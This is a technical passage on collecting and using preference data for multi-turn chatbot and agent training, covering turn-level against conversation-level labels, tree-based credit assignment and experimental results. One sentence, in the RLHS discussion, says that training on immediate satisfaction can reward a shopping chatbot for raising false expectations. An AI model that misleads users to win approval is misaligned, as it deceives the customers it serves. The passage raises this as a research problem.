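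New users would then talk to the trained models, in both single exchanges and longer conversations, without knowing which model they were using. The researchers should repeat the comparison at several budgets, since new prompts may be the best use of the first hundred hours but not of the thousandth. If they also published the time each step took, a developer with cheaper annotators or more expensive computing could check whether the result would still hold at those prices.

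## Whether ranked replies capture the quality of a whole conversation

In the houseplant tree, the judge ranked the general advice (A) above the question about watering (B). The conversation that continued from B reached the probable cause, while the one that continued from A got no further than a suggestion to try new soil. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs learns to score A above B, and none of those pairs corrects this, even though B led to the better conversation.

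### Three judgements of one reply

A person comparing two replies may judge how helpful each one is on its own, or predict which will lead to a better conversation. Both are turn-level preferences, and they look identical in a data file. A person can also compare the two conversations after both have finished, which gives a conversation-level preference. Chatbot Arena's parallel conversations can produce such comparisons, though most of its votes follow a single exchange.

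A forecast has an exact definition. If $R$ is the quality of the finished conversation, the long-run value of a reply $y$ after a history $h$ is

$$Q(h,y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid h, y\,]$$

which is the average over everything the user and the model might write afterwards. This value depends on the model as well as the reply. Suppose the finished houseplant conversation is worth 5 points if it starts with A, 9 if B leads to the correct explanation (E), and 4 if B leads to the plant food (F). If the model writes E with probability $p$, then B is worth $4 + 5p$ points, which is more than A only if $p$ is above 0.2. Asking a question pays off only when the model can use the answer, so an annotator who forecasts has to guess both what the user will say and how competent the model is.

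Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but asking for details may be better when it lacks information, and a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing the user's reaction. The researchers warn that preferences about intermediate turns could therefore be badly biased. OpenAssistant's volunteers also ranked replies without seeing the messages that followed, so their rankings probably reflect how good each reply looked at the time more than how they expected the conversation to go.

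### What sibling rankings leave undetermined

Sibling rankings have a further gap, which would remain even if every judge were perfectly reliable. Take the nine-message tree from OpenAssistant's published settings. R1 and R2 answer the opening prompt, R3 and R4 come later in the branch from R1, and R5 and R6 come later in the branch from R2. The tree has six replies to score but only three ranked pairs, and unlimited judgements of those pairs would determine only three differences. The two sets of scores below predict the same preferences for every pair:

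| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | Thread R1, R3 | Thread R2, R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second set | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |

The second set adds 3 points to both replies in the branch from R1. If a developer rates a thread by adding up its scores, the thread through R2 rates higher under the first set and the thread through R1 rates higher under the second. The order also reverses if the developer uses only the score of the last reply.

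In general, each of the three histories has its own constant, which the rankings do not determine. The constant for the opening prompt does not affect the comparison because it adds the same amount to both threads. The comparison depends on the difference between the other two constants, and sibling rankings give no information about that difference.

The problem would disappear if the judges had forecast correctly. R1's score would then already include the value of what was likely to follow, and a developer would choose the highest-scoring reply at each turn without adding up scores across turns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses an ideal chooser of this kind, whose odds of picking one option over another depend on the difference in their long-run value, as in the Bradley–Terry model.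 Such choices still do not determine the reward for each step, but all the rewards consistent with them agree on which option is best, as long as the environment stays the same.

With on-sight scores, the constants do affect what a model should do, especially when conversations vary in length. A model that maximises the total score gains by prolonging the conversation if typical replies score above zero, and by ending it if they score below. Adding a constant to every score can switch the model from one behaviour to the other, but comparisons between single replies would not reveal the change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for tasks that can end at different times. It also shows that comparisons of single steps cannot determine how much later rewards should count relative to earlier ones. For a chatbot, sibling rankings therefore do not determine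 whether a good diagnosis at the second turn makes up for a weaker first reply.

### How far a reward model fills the gap

A reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters instead of fitting a separate constant for each history. What it learns in one conversation therefore affects its scores in others, and in practice it can rank any two threads. If raters preferred explanations of a cause to guesses in hundreds of other conversations, the model will probably score E (let the roots dry out) above D (try new soil), although nobody compared them.

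But the training loss does not measure whether that ranking is correct. Two reward models could be equally accurate on unseen pairs of siblings and still rank two threads in opposite orders. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learned reward is applied to situations very different from those in training, it mostly reflects the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. A comparison between an early reply about houseplants and a late one about tax law relies almost entirely on that tendency.

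According to another of their theorems, the data may not determine how much a reply is worth after even a modest change in the users. Suppose half of all users answer the watering question with "every day" and half with "once a month", and the data show only that asking is worth 5 points on average. The first answer could lead to 8 points and the second to 2, or the other way round. The data fit both cases equally well, but if 90% of a new group of users water their plants every day, asking is worth 7.4 points in the first case and 2.6 in the second. The theorem covers this example because it lets the reward depend on what the user says next.

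Comparisons between replies with different histories, like the cross-prompt comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, would remove the ambiguity directly. In the nine-message tree, enough judgements between R3 and R5 would determine the missing difference. But a judge would have to read both threads to compare R3 with R5, which is close to comparing two conversations.

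### Teaching a simulated student

Shani and colleagues tested whether training on conversation-level preferences produces better models. They had Gemini Ultra write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic like photosynthesis to a student who prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussions or hands-on activities. The teacher doesn't know the preference in advance, and the student may become anxious, rude or disengaged if the teacher does something else. The team fine-tuned two T5 language models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one to play the student, and then tried to improve the teacher.

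Two baselines used turn-level preferences between alternative teacher replies to the same history. In one, Gemini saw only the conversation so far and the two replies. It was told to choose the reply that would lead to a better interaction, so its labels are forecasts and not just judgements of the replies themselves. In the other, the simulation continued the conversation from each reply, and Gemini compared the results. The team trained teachers on both kinds of labels with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that a model replaced the humans.

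For the conversation-level methods, Gemini compared two whole conversations about the same topic, which did not have to share any turns. Multi-turn RLHF trains a reward model on these comparisons and optimises the teacher for the score at the end of the conversation. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) uses a preference model instead of reward scores. The current teacher conducts two conversations, and the preference model estimates which is better. A second network estimates at each turn how likely the teacher's conversation is to be preferred, and training favours replies that improve those chances. In theory, MTPO converges to a teacher that no other teacher beats more than half the time, after allowing for a penalty on drifting from the starting model. A variant called MTPO-τ compares the teacher's conversations with those of a blend of its current and original versions.

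The table shows how often a Flan-T5 judge preferred the conversations of the teacher on the left:

| Teacher | Against supervised fine-tuning | Against RLHF on forecasts | Against RLHF on continued branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on forecasts | 83.6% | – | 51.5% |
| RLHF on continued branches | 80.3% | 48.5% | – |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

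The conversation-level methods beat both turn-level RLHF baselines in direct comparisons, but multi-turn RLHF did slightly worse than those baselines against the supervised teacher. If every teacher had a single Bradley–Terry score, the first column would imply that multi-turn RLHF beats RLHF on forecasts 42% of the time, but it actually did so 60.1% of the time. A single score per teacher evidently can't represent the judge's preferences, and MTPO doesn't require one.

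Shani and colleagues suggest three reasons for the advantage of whole conversations. First, turn-level reward models are inaccurate because it is hard to judge how one reply affects a conversation. Second, even a correct estimate of a reply's value becomes outdated as the teacher changes during training. Third, turn-level preferences compare only replies with the same history, so they cannot show how one path compares with a completely different one, which is the problem of the undetermined constants.

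The results fit the second and third reasons better than the first. Labels from continued branches reflect what happened after each reply, yet they worked no better than forecasts, so seeing the outcome was not enough to produce the advantage. A label based on a single continuation may also be noisy, since a conversation can go badly by chance after a good reply.

The effect was much larger for the larger teacher model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, multi-turn RLHF beat RLHF trained on forecasts 54.8% of the time for teachers with 770 million parameters and 82% for teachers with 3 billion. MTPO-τ won 72.3% of the time at the smaller size and at least 93% at the larger. In a separate task where a simulated dealer negotiates the price of a car, MTPO trained on preferences reached an average reward of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from reinforcement learning on the actual sale price.

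These experiments are a proof of concept, as the team says. The T5 models are tiny by current standards, the students are simulated, and a language model both defines and measures success. The instructions for this judge emphasise clear explanations, enthusiasm and active participation rather than whether the student understood the topic. Real students might learn more from a teacher that the judge scores lower.

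### Which turn was at fault

The main argument for turn-level labels is that a conversation-level label does not identify which turn made the conversation better or worse. If raters prefer one conversation to another, training may reward every reply in the preferred one, including the poor ones. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between complete sequences of actions do not determine how the total reward divides among the steps, but that all divisions consistent with the comparisons lead to the same best behaviour. This result assumes unlimited data, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and comparisons that cover everything that can happen.

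Real datasets are limited, and the other turns in a conversation add noise to a comparison of any one reply. Suppose the quality of a conversation is the sum of ten replies' contributions, which vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1. If one conversation has a reply exactly one point better than the reply at the same turn in the other, a perfect judge of the totals would prefer that conversation only 59% of the time, because the other nine turns often outweigh the difference. If the two conversations were identical before the eighth reply and differed by one point there, the figure would rise to 69%, since only two later replies could outweigh the difference. A perfect judge comparing only the two eighth replies would always choose the better one.

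*Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a customer service system may find out whether a transaction succeeded only when the conversation is over. Training on this sparse signal can produce fluent replies that neglect the required procedure. Preferences between whole conversations are also hard to collect, because people have to read two long conversations to supply one label. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) calls such comparisons often impractical for this reason.

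Comparing continuations at every turn would assign credit accurately, but the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. A tree with two replies at each of ten turns ends in 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional support chatbots, avoids building such a tree by combining two signals for each reply. An immediate score provides feedback on every turn, and the total of the rewards that followed the reply in the same conversation accounts for its later effects.

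### Branching at one turn

REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), builds a small conversation tree that branches at only one turn, chosen at random. The model talks to a simulated user up to that turn, then writes two alternative replies. Both conversations continue to the end, and a reward model scores only the two complete conversations.

Because the branches share a history, the difference between their final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in long-run value between the two replies. A single estimate may be far off, but the errors average out. With $R$ and $R'$ for the final scores, $\pi_t$ for the model before the update and $\eta$ for a setting that controls the size of the update, the loss is

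$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_t(y \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid h)}\right) - (R - R')\right]^2$$

The part in round brackets on the left is a difference of DPO scores, up to a constant factor. Any term that depends only on the history cancels, as in DPO, so REFUEL can improve the choice between the two replies without the values of those terms. It compares outcomes instead of judging the replies on sight.

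REFUEL also trains on histories that the model itself produced, whereas the earlier turns in stored conversations usually come from another model. Gao and colleagues tested the two changes separately with Llama 3 8B and conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the trained models with the original one. All four versions in the table use the same type of loss:

| Histories in training | Replies that training adjusts | Win rate, first turn | Win rate, fifth turn | Average of five turns |
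|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Last reply only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| From the model itself | Last reply only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| From the dataset | Any turn, by final score | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| From the model itself | Any turn, by final score (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change alone raised the average by about 2.7 points, and the two together raised it by 5.1. The test used 500 conversations, so the win rate at any single turn has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the smaller differences are uncertain. REFUEL's first replies won less often than the simplest method's, but its fifth replies won 10 points more often, which suggests that the best-looking first reply is not always the best basis for a conversation.

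The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had a higher average, 61.2%, but REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model did better at the fourth and fifth turns. In a second experiment, the user's messages came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, while the version that used the model's own histories but adjusted only the last reply won 80.2%. This experiment gives little evidence about clarifying questions, because a fixed message cannot answer a question the model has just asked.

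### Labelling a reply by what follows

Ordinary pairwise records can also use outcome labels. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who see only the next reply prefer complete answers that presume what the user meant. They tested a different labelling method on factual questions that can have several correct answers, such as a question about football that may concern either of two sports. For each correct answer, a simulated user who expects it responds to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gives its final answer. The more users get the answer they expect, the higher the clarifying question scores.

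The researchers then trained models with DPO on pairs of clarifying questions. The candidate questions were the same in every condition, but the labels came either from Starling, a reward model trained on single-turn preferences, or from the success of the final answers. The table gives the F1 score, which combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the expected answers it found:

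| Model | Before DPO | Labels from the single-turn reward model | Labels from the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the final answers gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than labels from Starling, the single-turn reward model, which barely helped two of the three models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when replies are judged, because the final-answer labels also used the correct answers, which Starling didn't have. A fairer baseline would give the correct answers to a judge that rates each reply on sight.

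These models always asked a question. A Llama 2 version that could choose between asking and answering directly scored 24.3, but averaged 1.56 turns instead of 2. To discourage needless questions, Zhang and colleagues favoured the direct answer whenever it did as well as asking. The experiment covers at most one clarifying question per conversation, and all its users are simulated.

CollabLLM extends this approach to longer tasks. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, generate several possible replies at a given turn, simulate the next few turns after each and score the resulting conversations. The score has three parts:

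$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

The middle term penalises long conversations, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The average score over the simulated futures estimates the reply's long-run value. Ranking the replies by this estimate produces chosen and rejected replies for DPO, so the training file can keep the same flat format, with different labels.

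One of their examples closely resembles the houseplant case. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. Reply A is code based on several assumptions, including that the user wants common words removed. Reply B is a question about what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. After two or three simulated turns, B had led to a correct program, and its long-run score was much higher than A's.

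The team trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user. The table compares the version trained with DPO on newly generated replies with the base model and with a base model prompted to ask questions:

| Measure | Base model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
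| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline, with absolute gains of 1.8 to 4 points. The interactivity score rose much more, but the training reward included interactivity. A separate comparison on document writing gives more direct evidence for the value of looking ahead. Rewards that accounted for later turns gave better results there than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward also counted efficiency and interactivity.

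Unusually among these studies, CollabLLM's team also tested its model on people. They asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three models over at least eight turns. Participants reported 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM and spent 10.4% less time with it than with the base model. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the base model fell while ratings of CollabLLM rose. The study did not include a model trained on the same tasks with immediate rewards, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training rather than the labels.

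The trained model also asked too many questions. On a test it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the base model, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. Training with a simulated user that patiently answers every question may lead a model to underestimate how much questions burden real users.

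### Recent methods and the remaining gap

Turn-level pairs are still in use. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) generates several spoken replies to each user turn, scores them for meaning, sound and style, and trains on the preferred and rejected replies with DPO. *Iterative Policy Optimization* keeps the convenience of single-turn training but optimizes for the whole conversation. It collects conversations between rounds of deployment and scores new replies to those histories without simulating the rest of the conversation. It also gives a theoretical proof that the single-turn training step improves the multi-turn objective.

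Newer evaluations measure individual replies and whole conversations separately. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, has human annotations for both individual turns and whole conversations, so researchers can test whether an automatic judge is reliable at each level. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. A win rate below 50% for the conversational reply means the model does worse in conversation than on equivalent single prompts. This comparison indicates that conversational ability is partly distinct from the ability to answer single prompts, a difference that a reward model tested only on isolated prompts could miss.

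Even a judgement of the finished conversation may come too early. *RLHS* (2025) considers a chatbot that advises shoppers, where a customer may be satisfied when the chat ends and only later discover that the product lacks a feature they wanted. Training on immediate satisfaction can reward the chatbot for raising false expectations. RLHS simulates the purchase and its result before asking for feedback. In the houseplant example, the equivalent would be to ask the user a few weeks later whether the plant had recovered. None of the conversation-level labels above would record that outcome.

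## Trees generated and scored by machine

The judge of the houseplant tree ranked replies just by reading them. When a language model writes every branch and a program can check the result, scoring the end of a branch takes almost no work, so a developer can instead score each earlier reply by the results of the branches that follow it.

Most of this work concerns agents, language models that act through tools such as a search engine or a shopping website. In these trees, a reply may be a search query or a click, and the next message often comes from the tool instead of a user. A run is a thread from the first prompt to an end of the tree.

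### Averaging scores up a tree

The method has five steps:

1. At some turn, have the model write several replies to the same history.
2. Continue each reply to the end of the task, possibly branching again on the way.
3. Score each end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Give each earlier reply the average score of the branches below it.
5. Compare siblings by their averages, and train the model towards the better ones.

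*Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines the averages with a formula that refers to itself. If $R(n)$ is the score of an end and $C(n)$ is the set of messages directly below message $n$, then

$$V(n) = \begin{cases} R(n) & \text{if } n \text{ is an end} \\ \dfrac{1}{|C(n)|} \displaystyle\sum_{c \in C(n)} V(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a simulated user has a plant with waterlogged roots, and a program checks whether the conversation ends with that diagnosis. As before, A is general advice and B is a question about watering. The model writes two second-turn replies in each branch and finishes the conversation twice from each. Without the user's messages, the tree looks like this:

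```
U1  The plant is dying
├── A  General advice                average 0.25
│   ├── D  Try new soil              average 0      ends: 0, 0
│   └── G  Ask about drainage        average 0.5    ends: 1, 0
└── B  Question about watering       average 0.75
    ├── E  Let the roots dry out     average 1      ends: 1, 1
    └── F  Add plant food            average 0.5    ends: 1, 0
```

A judge who ranks replies by reading them might put A above B, G above D and E above F. Those rankings don't show whether conversations through A or through B turn out better. The averages show that conversations through B led to the diagnosis three times as often as those through A. They also put replies from different branches on one scale. G, the better reply after A, did no better than F, the worse reply after B.

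Scoring each reply by its best end instead of its average would hide the difference between A and B, because both can lead to a success. But four ends per reply is very few. If all eight ends were coin flips, B would still lead A by at least this much 14% of the time.

The formula weights each branch equally, however many ends it has. Suppose one branch has a single end that scores 1, and its sibling has three ends that each score 0. The formula gives their parent 0.5, while a plain average of the four ends gives 0.25. If the model wrote both replies as independent samples, 0.5 is the better estimate, because the developer's decision to continue one reply more often than the other shouldn't affect their weights.

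### Turning the branches into preference pairs

*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced UltraInteract, an early dataset of machine-made trees that does not use averaging. It covers 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic. At each turn, it pairs a correct attempt with an incorrect one. A branch ends at the correct attempt and continues from the incorrect one, with feedback from a Python interpreter and a critique by GPT-4, for up to five turns.

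Unlike a chain of pairs, which continues from the preferred reply, this method continues from the rejected one, so many of its histories contain a mistake. Because the problems come with known solutions, the label depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A wrong attempt that shows where the difficulty lies is therefore rated no higher than a useless one.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the 220,000 pairs and those from UltraFeedback, with mixed results. Its score on LeetCode programming problems fell from 20.0% to 8.3%, but its success rate over several turns rose from 15.4% to 20.6% on programming and from 28.4% to 32.4% on mathematics. Two other preference methods improved the model's overall performance, so the trees were probably not the main problem.

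Newer datasets label a reply by the outcome it leads to. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter agent complete tasks in simulated software environments. At selected turns they restored the environment to its earlier state, sampled alternative actions and let the agent finish the task from each. A program checked the results. If one action led to success and another from the same turn led to failure, the two became an ordinary DPO pair, and the training loss excluded everything after them.

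Training on 1,150 such pairs after supervised fine-tuning raised the agent's scores by 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points on three tests of tool use. The largest gain, on a test with 89 tasks, amounts to three more tasks solved. The experiment had no comparison agent trained on the same actions with labels assigned without looking at the outcome, so it doesn't isolate how much looking at the outcome helped.

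Fully branched trees yield few preference pairs for the work they take. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) describes trees of coaching conversations that branch at 10 points to produce 81 complete conversations of 17 messages each. A model judge scores the coach's messages, and the software passes the scores up the tree. Each tree gives at most 30 pairs, which would be a poor return on human labour, but this method requires only computing.

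### Trees against separate runs at equal budget

Agent training often uses reinforcement learning directly, without storing preference pairs. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several separate runs for a prompt and compares each run's score with the group's average. It gives every action in a run the same credit, so the credit assignment problem returns.

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether trees do better with the same amount of computation. Their main comparison trained Qwen2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to search Wikipedia for answers to multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The method starts each tree with one complete run, picks random points in it and has the model continue again from each. A new branch takes half as much computation as a full run on average,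 so two trees with two extra branches each produce six finished runs with the computation of four.

The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four sets of multi-hop questions. The budget is the cost per training prompt, measured in complete runs:

| Budget | Separate runs | Trees with two extra branches | Fewer trees with five or six extra branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 | – |
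| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 | – |
| 8 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 37.3 |

Trees did better than separate runs at every budget, and trees with a budget of 4 beat separate runs with a budget of 16. The trees' lead was largest when there were few runs. Raising the budget above 4 hardly helped the trees.

More finished runs explain only part of the lead. At a budget of 4, Ji and colleagues also trained a version that compared each run with the average of all six, ignoring which tree it came from. It scored 33.8, two points above separate runs. Also comparing each run with the average of its own tree accounted for the other three points. Training collapsed with the within-tree comparison alone, because an average of three runs is too noisy, but that comparison worked by itself with seven runs per tree.

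The gains from trees varied with the task and the model. They were limited on questions that usually need only one search, because such short runs offer few places to branch. There, trees scored 50.0 against 48.1 at a budget of 4 and 51.7 against 51.2 at a budget of 16. On multi-hop questions, at the default budget of 4, trees led by 1.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by 3.5 points with the 14-billion-parameter version.

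Ji and colleagues prove that if every branch ends with a score of 0 or 1, the within-tree comparison updates the model in the same direction as DPO does on a pair of one successful and one failed continuation. Only the size of the update differs. If the model succeeds from a given point with probability $p$, the tree method's update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, while in their simplified version of DPO with $\beta = 1$ it is proportional to $1-p$. At $p = 0.1$ these are 0.09 and 0.9. DPO's update is largest where the model nearly always fails. The tree method's update is small there because it has few successes to learn from.

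### Why siblings make a cleaner comparison

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, explain why comparing runs with a shared history reduces noise. The variance of the final score $R$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid h)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(V(h)\big)$$

The second part comes from differences between histories $h$, and it cancels when all the compared runs share the same history. In the houseplant example, the ends have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.0625 comes from the choice between A and B. Comparing E only with F therefore removes that quarter of the variance, which has nothing to do with either reply. The difference between the branches still counts in the comparison of A with B one turn earlier.

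In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, He and colleagues raised the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 62.1% with GRPO to 67.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the success rate rose from 24.0% to 29.8%. They report using equal numbers of scored ends in these comparisons. In a separate WebShop test with 13 ends per prompt, the version without branching reached 62.4%, so having more ends does not explain the lead.

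Where the tree branched mattered almost as much. Branching where the model was least certain of its next action gave the 67.8%, and branching at random points gave 64.5%. Branching where it was *most* certain gave 60.8%, worse than no branching, because the siblings were nearly identical.

### Building the tree afterwards

Separate runs sometimes pass through the same situation by chance, and software can then arrange them as a tree without generating anything new. *PTGPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for exact states that several runs of a task share, such as the same page of an online shop, and groups the runs by the action that followed. The credit for an action is the average score of the runs that took it, minus the average score of all the runs that reached the state before it. In the houseplant example, the average at the opening prompt is 0.5, so B gets +0.25 and A gets −0.25.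 Choosing E after B gets another +0.25.

With eight runs per task, Qwen2.5 1.5B trained with this method had a 92.6% success rate on household tasks in a text game, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, the success rate was 74.3%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO. An existing method that also groups runs by state, but credits each action with everything that happened later, reached 84.8% on the household tasks and 67.5% on WebShop. Building the trees and calculating the credits added 1.7 seconds to each training round, which otherwise took about 211 seconds.

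Free-text answers rarely repeat each other exactly. In *LEAF*, Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers to a spoken question and group those whose wording is identical up to a chosen point, using at most two such points. They choose points where the model produced an unlikely word, because looking only for the most widely shared openings would favour stock phrases. They report better results than GRPO on spoken question answering and speech translation with the same number of answers.

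Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCOAST*, instead group steps with similar meanings, using worked solutions to medical questions. From the resulting trees they train a small model to score partial solutions. Each step $k$ gets a value $y(k)$ that combines the share of correct ends below it with its closeness to the nearest correct end. The scorer $v$ then trains on pairs of siblings, with $k^+$ for the one with the higher value:

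$$\mathcal{L} = -\eta \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\eta)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

$$\Delta = v(k^+) - v(k^-), \qquad \eta = \sigma\big(y(k^+) - y(k^-)\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$ this would be the ordinary pairwise loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Here the loss is lowest when the scores differ by as much as the values do. If value is only the share of correct ends, B's is 0.75 and A's is 0.25, so $\eta$ is 0.62 and the best gap between their scores is 0.5.

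But like human rankings of siblings, the loss doesn't put scores from different branches on a common scale. The researchers also use the scorer to choose among complete solutions from different branches, which the loss doesn't directly train it to do. Training the scorer to predict $y(k)$ itself would avoid this problem.

On multiple-choice questions from the datasets used in training, choosing the highest-scoring solution instead of the majority answer raised accuracy from 35.9% to 44.5% for Gemma 2 9B and from 54.9% to 57.7% for Qwen3 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 53.0%.

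### Computing saved by shared histories

Branches with the same history can share its calculations, because those calculations don't depend on what comes later. During training, the software adds up the corrections from all the branches before applying them to the shared part.

Long conversations repeat text even without branching if developers unroll them into one example per turn, each including all earlier turns. Ten equally long turns then become 55 turns' worth of text, of which only 10 are distinct.

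In *AREAL-DTA*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much text training examples share on τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests. Storing each shared beginning once reduced the number of tokens 9.43-fold. The runs came from ordinary GRPO training and shared long instructions as well as earlier turns. Part of the reduction comes from storing each turn as a separate example, since it falls to 5.56-fold when examples fully contained in longer ones are excluded.

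The method increased training throughput on a single processor by a factor of up to 8.31, but the whole process, including generating new runs, became only 1.28 times as fast for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.28 times as fast for one with 8 billion. The method visits one branch at a time and frees its memory before moving to the next, so memory use depends on the length of the longest run rather than the size of the whole tree.

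How much text repeats depends on how developers sample and store the runs. *psRL* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of WebShop tokens were repeats when each run was one training example, and 90% when each turn was a separate example. The share fell to 22% when the agent replaced its history with a summary at each turn, because the rewritten history no longer matched the earlier text. The paper also found that tree and turn-by-turn methods shift much of the computation from generating runs to updating the model, which makes it more valuable to share computation across repeated text.

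The same technique can speed up training on human preference data, even in the flat format. The preferred and rejected replies in a record share a prompt. Processing that prompt only once made DPO up to 1.5 times as fast in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024). Software can also find shared histories across flat records by comparing their text, so this saving is not a reason to collect trees.

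### What carries over to human judgements

Averaging also works for human scores. An OpenAssistant tree with nine messages contains four complete conversations. If volunteers rated all four on a common scale, averaging the ratings under each first-turn reply would allow comparisons between branches, which the sibling rankings don't provide. However, each average would cover only two conversations, and both would depend on the same follow-up from one volunteer.

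Machines can compensate for such noise by running many conversations. To distinguish a reply that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, with a difference twice its standard error, they need about 200 finished conversations from each. Reinforcement learning can use fewer because errors average out over many prompts, but having people rate even a few endings per reply would be expensive.

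Software environments can also be restored to a saved state, so every branch can start from identical conditions. In work by He and colleagues, saving the state took between 0.04 and 1.9 seconds. A person who has read one reply cannot be reset in this way. Different people can follow different branches, but then the results reflect differences between the people as well as between the replies.

The larger obstacle is that most conversations have no outcome a program can check. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) applied the tree method to counselling about smoking and obesity. GPT-3.5 played the patients and filled in the questionnaires used as scores. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for seven rounds on replies that GPT-3.5 had judged either immediately or after five more simulated messages (look-ahead). The model scored 3.45 before training, 3.78 at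 best without look-ahead and 3.98 at best with it. The difference between the two trained models was statistically significant only for the part of the questionnaire about the patient's relationship with the counsellor. Both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old, but a newer judge's scores would still be opinions, unlike the factual checks a program makes in an agent task.

Simulated users add a bias that generating more branches cannot remove. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they showed little of the frustration or ambiguity that real users did. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and the simulated users gave more positive feedback.

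This could reverse a comparison between branches. B's average of 0.75 assumes that every user answers the question about watering. If some real users leave instead and those conversations score 0, B is better than A only when more than a third of users answer.
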